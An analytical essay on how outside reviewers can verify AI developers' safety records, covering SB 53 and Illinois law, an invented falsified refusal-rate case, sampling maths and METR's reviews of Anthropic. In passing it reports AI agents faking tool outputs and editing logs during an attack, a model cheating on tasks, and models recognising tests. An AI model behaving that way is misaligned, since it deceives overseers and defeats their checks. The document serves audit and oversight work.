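California's law, SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

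The law does not require developers to provide the number of versions tested, the excluded runs or the transcripts. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, but the law sets no retention period for test data. Its ban on misleading statements could still cover a record of selected results, since true results can mislead. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

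A false test result is not in itself a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and injuries or deaths caused by a stolen model or by loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that fails to notice a problem has no duty to report it, as under the American rules on nuclear parts.

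SB 53 itself protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The person who noticed the copied data at Sellafield was an employment agency contractor, whom SB 53 might well not have protected.

In September 2026 California added one law that sets rules for organisations that assess AI systems and another that creates a registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the assessment scheme as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The registry may not be ready until January 2029, the deadline in the June version of the bill, as summarised by CalMatters. OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to make independent assessments compulsory.

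New York gives developers less time than California to report an incident, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out while California's law was still a bill. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models it classes as posing "systemic risk" to test them, document the tests and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts to examine a model, and fine a provider for "incomplete" answers. The power to fine is better suited to dealing with curated records than anything in the American laws, but it applies only to what the Commission receives, so a selective table in a public system card could escape it.

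Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law the first in any state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI models. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own framework, with an exception for statements made in good faith, according to Greenberg Traurig. A large developer that fails to correct false information in its state registration can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The bill the legislature passed set a 72-hour limit for incident reports, according to Particle News.

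The yearly audits, which Latham & Watkins describes as compliance audits, start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same start date for the duty to have a safety framework, which the auditors will need to measure a company against. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor who reads a company's procedures but none of its transcripts could miss altered results, as the first auditors at Le Creusot did.

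## How a reviewer can test an AI safety record

Outside reviewers of an AI company's safety case mostly judge whether the argument makes sense. They have had fewer chances to check whether its numbers are true. The nuclear cases suggest eight steps for checking them, from counting the test runs to interviewing staff in private. Reviewers have tried some of these steps on AI records, while others are inferences from manufacturing.

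An invented example shows what a reviewer could find at each step. A developer bases a safety case on how often its model refuses dangerous requests, and the developer's own rules require a refusal rate of at least 95 percent. The company's computers logged 5,000 runs, each consisting of one request and the model's answer. The safety case reports only 4,600 of them, with 4,508 refusals, or 98 percent. Someone has also changed 46 of the reported verdicts (1 percent) from "harmful" to "harmless". The reviewer starts with only the safety case.

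### Counting the runs

The reviewer first needs a list of every run, because the published table, like a forge's submitted file, doesn't show how many tests there were. The list must come from a system that the people who wrote the safety case don't control. The software that schedules jobs on the company's computers may keep such a list, as may the system that charges each team for computing time. Read-only access is enough.

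The reviewer should next match each logged run to a reported one and ask about the rest. In the example, 400 runs are left over. There may be a good explanation, such as software crashes, trials of draft questions, or jobs started twice by mistake. The reviewer should check whether staff recorded the reason for each exclusion before they saw the score, and then read the transcripts. If faults occurred at random, harmful answers should be about as common among the excluded runs as among the others. A slightly higher rate among the excluded runs proves little, because long answers may be more likely both to crash the software and to contain something harmful.

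The missing runs could matter more than the altered ones. With the 46 verdicts corrected, the model refused 4,462 of the 4,600 reported requests, or 97 percent, so it still passes. But if more than 112 of the 400 missing answers were harmful, the rate over all 5,000 runs would be below 95 percent. The reviewer can't discover this by checking reported runs, because the missing ones aren't among them. The reviewer needs to check the 400 separately, and they are few enough to read in full.

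Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done a check of this kind on its own data. It used an AI model to scan the simulated tasks it trains Claude on for any that might reward seeking power. The scan failed on 4 percent of the tasks, a figure Anthropic disclosed in private correspondence with METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic's staff then reviewed the unscanned tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that this substantially reduced its uncertainty.

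A determined developer could run the embarrassing tests on other machines or log them as something else. The reviewer could compare the list with the company's total computing time, but this is hard to do well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, expects less thorough audits to take such figures on trust.

Someone could also delete entries later. A tamper-evident log makes this harder to hide because each entry includes a short code, called a hash, calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If anyone changes or removes an entry, the later codes no longer match. The company could recalculate the codes to hide the change, so the reviewer should keep a copy of the latest one for comparison. Even an unaltered entry may have been false when it was written.

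### Tracing 299 scores

The reviewer then picks reported runs at random and traces each one back to its source data. Before the draw, the company should hand over hashes of all the transcripts and verdicts, so that nobody can alter a file undetected once the reviewer asks for it. The company must not choose the sample or know it in advance.

With 1 percent of the scores altered, the formula for sampling the Le Creusot files gives a chance of 0.99ⁿ that n random picks miss them all. To bring this down to 5 percent, the reviewer needs

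n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

A sample of 299 runs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered score. The reviewer won't pick the same run twice, so 289 would be enough for a set of 4,600, but 299 is safer to remember because it is enough for a set of any size.

A reviewer needs the raw transcript, the scoring rules and the history of each verdict, including the name of anyone who changed it, to recognise altered scores. A reviewer who recognises only half of them needs 598 runs.

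Changed verdicts may be honest corrections, but they can still inflate a safety score if staff reread only the answers marked as harmful. Suppose that an AI grader marked 138 answers as harmful, and that staff reread them and correctly overturned 46. Nobody reread the 4,462 answers marked as harmless. If the grader was wrong about 1 percent of those, it missed about 45 harmful answers, and the corrected score would be too high by about as much as if someone had invented the 46 changes.

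Something similar happened in a survey that Anthropic used as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

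When METR asked about the follow-ups, it learned that one of the five people had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had judged that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected the company to correct this and published an updated review that allowed for the change.

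Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and its system card disclosed the five original answers. The reported result was still wrong, and METR found this only because it could ask about individual responses. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even 16 such answers would have been compatible with a fairly high risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises the decision to follow up only with people whose answers implied more risk, a problem shared by laboratories that retest only the steel samples that fail.

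Random tracing is a good way to detect that something is wrong, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much. The 299 runs would contain about three altered scores on average. If the reviewer found exactly three, the total among the 4,600 could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 130. A random sample can also miss a few changes that matter a great deal. If 40 of the requests were about pathogens and someone had altered only five of those verdicts, the sample would have about a 29 percent chance of including at least one, so the reviewer should trace all 40.

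Reviewers of AI safety records have an advantage over nuclear inspectors, because they can have a second AI grader rescore all 4,600 transcripts. If the second grader wrongly disputed 2 percent of the honest verdicts, it would flag about 90 of them along with most of the altered ones, and a person could read every flagged transcript. For important reviews, METR recommends using several different models and having people check their judgements, so that one model's blind spot does less damage.

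### When the transcript is false

Tracing works only if the transcripts are true, and they may not be. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false tool outputs. Tool outputs are the results a computer returns when an agent runs a command. The agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another.

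The false outputs that the investigators saw were easy to spot because the agents were only testing the method. The agents also edited some action logs, but the investigators saw no sign that the agents had managed to change the separate records from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. When a test lets a model use a computer, it would therefore be sensible to keep a second log on a machine the model can't reach and compare the two. A simple test of refusals gives the model little opportunity to alter records, so in the invented example a person is more likely to have falsified them.

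### Copies, gaps and drafts

With the full set of transcripts, the reviewer can search for repeated answers and for gaps in the run numbers or times. Repeated answers from an AI model are weaker evidence of falsification than the repeated measurements at Sellafield, because many models refuse in the same few words, some settings make a model give the same answer every time, and software may reuse a stored answer to save money. But two identical 500-word answers would need explaining if the test should have produced random variation.

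Even then, the search would catch only a lazy forger, because an AI model can write 46 different, believable refusals in seconds. A developer could also repeat a dangerous request until the model refused it and keep only that answer. The transcript would be genuine and the verdict correct, so only the list of all runs would reveal the earlier attempts.

Comparing drafts of the safety case with the final text can reveal a result that someone softened or removed. In the example, an early draft that mentioned 5,000 runs would lead the reviewer to the missing 400. The reviewer needs the document's editing history and preferably its comments. Most changes will be innocent, since authors correct mistakes and respond to criticism. METR compared the 11 February and 3 March 2026 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and dropped two significant objections and six minor ones after Anthropic's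 revisions.

Anthropic also told METR privately about problems with the method of one experiment, which were disclosed in neither version. The experiment measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and the model probably did worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

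Staff can keep a result out of the drafts by discussing it by phone. Japan Steel Works recorded its irregularities in internal communication sheets that its customers did not know to request. A reviewer should therefore ask where staff discuss bad results and request those messages as well as the drafts.

### Running the tests again

Rerunning the same test is the closest equivalent to cutting fresh samples from the steel. The reviewer needs the exact version of the model, its settings and the scoring software, and needs to know that this model is the one the company released. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking this with statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's output that help distinguish it from other models.

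Rerunning a few hundred requests would not expose the 46 altered scores. The model's true refusal rate is 97 percent and the reported rate is 98. With 400 requests, the standard error of the new result is about 0.9 points, so the reviewer couldn't distinguish the two. Rerunning all 4,600 would reduce the standard error of the difference to about a third of a point, and a one-point gap would be hard to explain by chance. An honest company could still get a different result if it had updated the model or the scoring software since the original test. Tracing takes less work when the changes are small, but reruns are more useful when someone may have invented much of the data.

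A developer could defeat a rerun by supplying a more cautious version of the model, or by recognising the reviewer's requests and blocking them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to run their tests in an environment where the company can't observe or influence them. This would not help if the model itself recognised that it was being tested. METR considered that possibility a significant weakness in Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6.

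Outside testers have so far mostly run their own tests. METR measures the length of the software tasks that each Claude model can complete, and it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 of these runs, compared with five for the previous model, although the set-ups differed. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that some of these projects gave testers access to the models' reasoning or to internal documents. Such tests help show whether a model is dangerous, but not whether the company reported its own tests honestly.

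METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on its own tests and on the months of public use since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. As with the Fessenheim shell, the company's conclusion was probably right before Anthropic had adequate evidence for it.

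### Asking staff in private

Interviews can reveal what no file contains, such as an instruction to leave out a bad result. The reviewer should choose whom to interview, with no manager present, and should ask which tests are missing from the safety case. It makes more sense to start with the people who ran the scoring than to choose people at random. If four of the 100 people who worked on the invented safety case knew about the altered scores, ten random interviews would have about a 35 percent chance of including at least one of them, and that person might say nothing.

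METR tried a version of this in 2025. It first sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that the company had to confirm or explain, including that the model had never deliberately done badly in tests. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It then asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

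One interview is very weak evidence, but the written questions were more useful. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Its first answer looks like an honest mistake.

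Contradictions between employees are often innocent too, because most people know only their own part of a project and memories differ. A company trying to deceive a reviewer could coach its staff or make them afraid to talk. At Japan Steel Works, employees often kept quiet about misconduct until investigators raised it, so it helps to bring specific questions from the earlier steps.

### What reviewers have been given

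METR's reviews of Anthropic and the investigation at OpenAI give the best public picture of the access that companies allow.

| Subject of the review | What the company provided | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal review of it, sample data from tests, written and spoken answers | One private interview, and estimates of training compute that METR could not verify |
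| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could veto publication |
| Anthropic's report on automated research, spring 2026 | The survey questions, some monitoring results, an internal review | Only summaries of the survey follow-ups, and Anthropic could veto publication |
| OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and conversations with staff | OpenAI chose the period, and its safeguards were outside the agreed scope |

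The OpenAI investigators had the most source data but very little time. Three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprinted the start of their report. They took no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic never used its veto, and METR made only one small change to protect confidential details. But readers can't know whether a much more damaging review would have been published, and METR wants future companies to be allowed only to redact sensitive information.

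METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist for GPT-5 made the test results more trustworthy. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, METR announced that March.

None of METR's reviews of Anthropic describes an independent list of test runs or a random sample of scores, so several steps in the procedure are based on experience in the nuclear industry.

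| Step | Experience with AI records | Closest nuclear experience |
|---|---|---|
| Get an independent list of runs | Apparently none | At Japan Steel Works, customers did not know which internal records to request |
| Match the list to the reported runs | Anthropic checked the tasks that its own scan had missed | South Korea's review tried to match certificates to their issuers |
| Draw a random sample | Proposed for audits | ASNR sampled laboratory results at Le Creusot in 2026 |
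| Trace figures to source data | METR traced one survey result part of the way | ASNR compared results with the source data |
| Look for copies and gaps | Apparently none | Investigators found copied lots at Sellafield |
| Compare drafts | METR compared versions of Anthropic's reports | Auditors compared conflicting files at Le Creusot |
| Rerun tests | Outsiders have run new tests, but seldom repeated a company's own | KHNP retested its cable, and Areva made replicas of the Fessenheim shell |
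| Interview staff privately | METR interviewed one employee | Areva asked employees what the double bars meant |

### Plans for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The lowest takes a few weeks, relies heavily on what the company says and can't detect intentional concealment. They class METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits at this level. A second-level audit takes months. The auditors sample the testing logs, interview people across the company and rerun some of its evaluations, which should be enough to catch a company that reports only its favourable results. The third level requires several years of continuous access. The fourth is meant to detect deliberate deception, but Brundage and colleagues say it is not yet feasible.

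According to the proposal, second-level auditors would still miss sophisticated fraud, partly because they assume their samples are representative. That assumption is much safer if the auditor draws the sample at random from a list that the company can't edit. A second-level audit could then detect the 46 altered scores, but not runs that the company never logged.

Miles Brundage founded an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in more of this work. But the proposal openly describes what each level would miss.

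In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Brundage's institute, replied that evaluators should have the same access to systems, data and tools as the company's own assessors, be free to publish and face no retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). These conditions would rule out a veto like Anthropic's. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also supported a plan to make outside reviews compulsory.

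In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

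### Security, privacy and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A stolen model could be used without its safeguards, and competitors would like to know how a company trains its models. When a developer tests a model on weapons or hacking, the transcripts may contain instructions that nobody should publish.

The concern about theft is strongest for the model itself, but most of the procedure needs only logs, transcripts and scoring rules. The reviewer can read these on the company's premises or on a computer the company monitors, and specialists can handle the dangerous ones. Rerunning the tests requires access to the model, but not a copy. The non-profit OpenMined, working with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, has tried out a system that protects both the model and the tester's questions, but so far only with small models not in commercial use.

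Experience with redactions is fairly encouraging. METR found the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage reports largely justified, though it thought one label was incomplete and Anthropic could have published part of one passage. For its later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it will show redacted passages to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions are appropriate.

Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because the usual solution removes what the reviewer needs. Companies can't freely share customers' conversations, and employees may answer a survey more honestly if outsiders won't read their replies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but a summary isn't source data. With Anthropic's survey, METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed the five employees to change their answers,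 but it couldn't check because it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It would be better to remove the names and show the reviewer the original words. For customers' data, the reviewer could write a search, run it on the company's computers and take away only the totals. Many safety tests use invented requests, so they raise no privacy problem.

Brundage and colleagues very tentatively estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year above that. Checking scores would be a small part of the cost. At ten minutes each, one person would need about three weeks to check the 299 traced runs and the 400 missing ones in the invented example. Transcripts of agents that work for hours would take much longer.

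An auditor paid by the company it audits may worry about losing the next contract, and the South Korean cable case shows what can happen when testers and customers are too close. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on any one client and call for urgent research into other ways of paying them.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, adds that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety processes but can't replace them. This is true of forges too, but it is an argument for having both.

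Delay may be the hardest objection to answer. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. On 6 March 2026, METR began its review of Anthropic's report on automated research, and it delivered its final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the report did not cover. A company could avoid some of the delay by giving the reviewer access to the run log before testing starts and supplying hashes of the transcripts each day. The reviewer could then trace scores while the staff were still writing the safety case.
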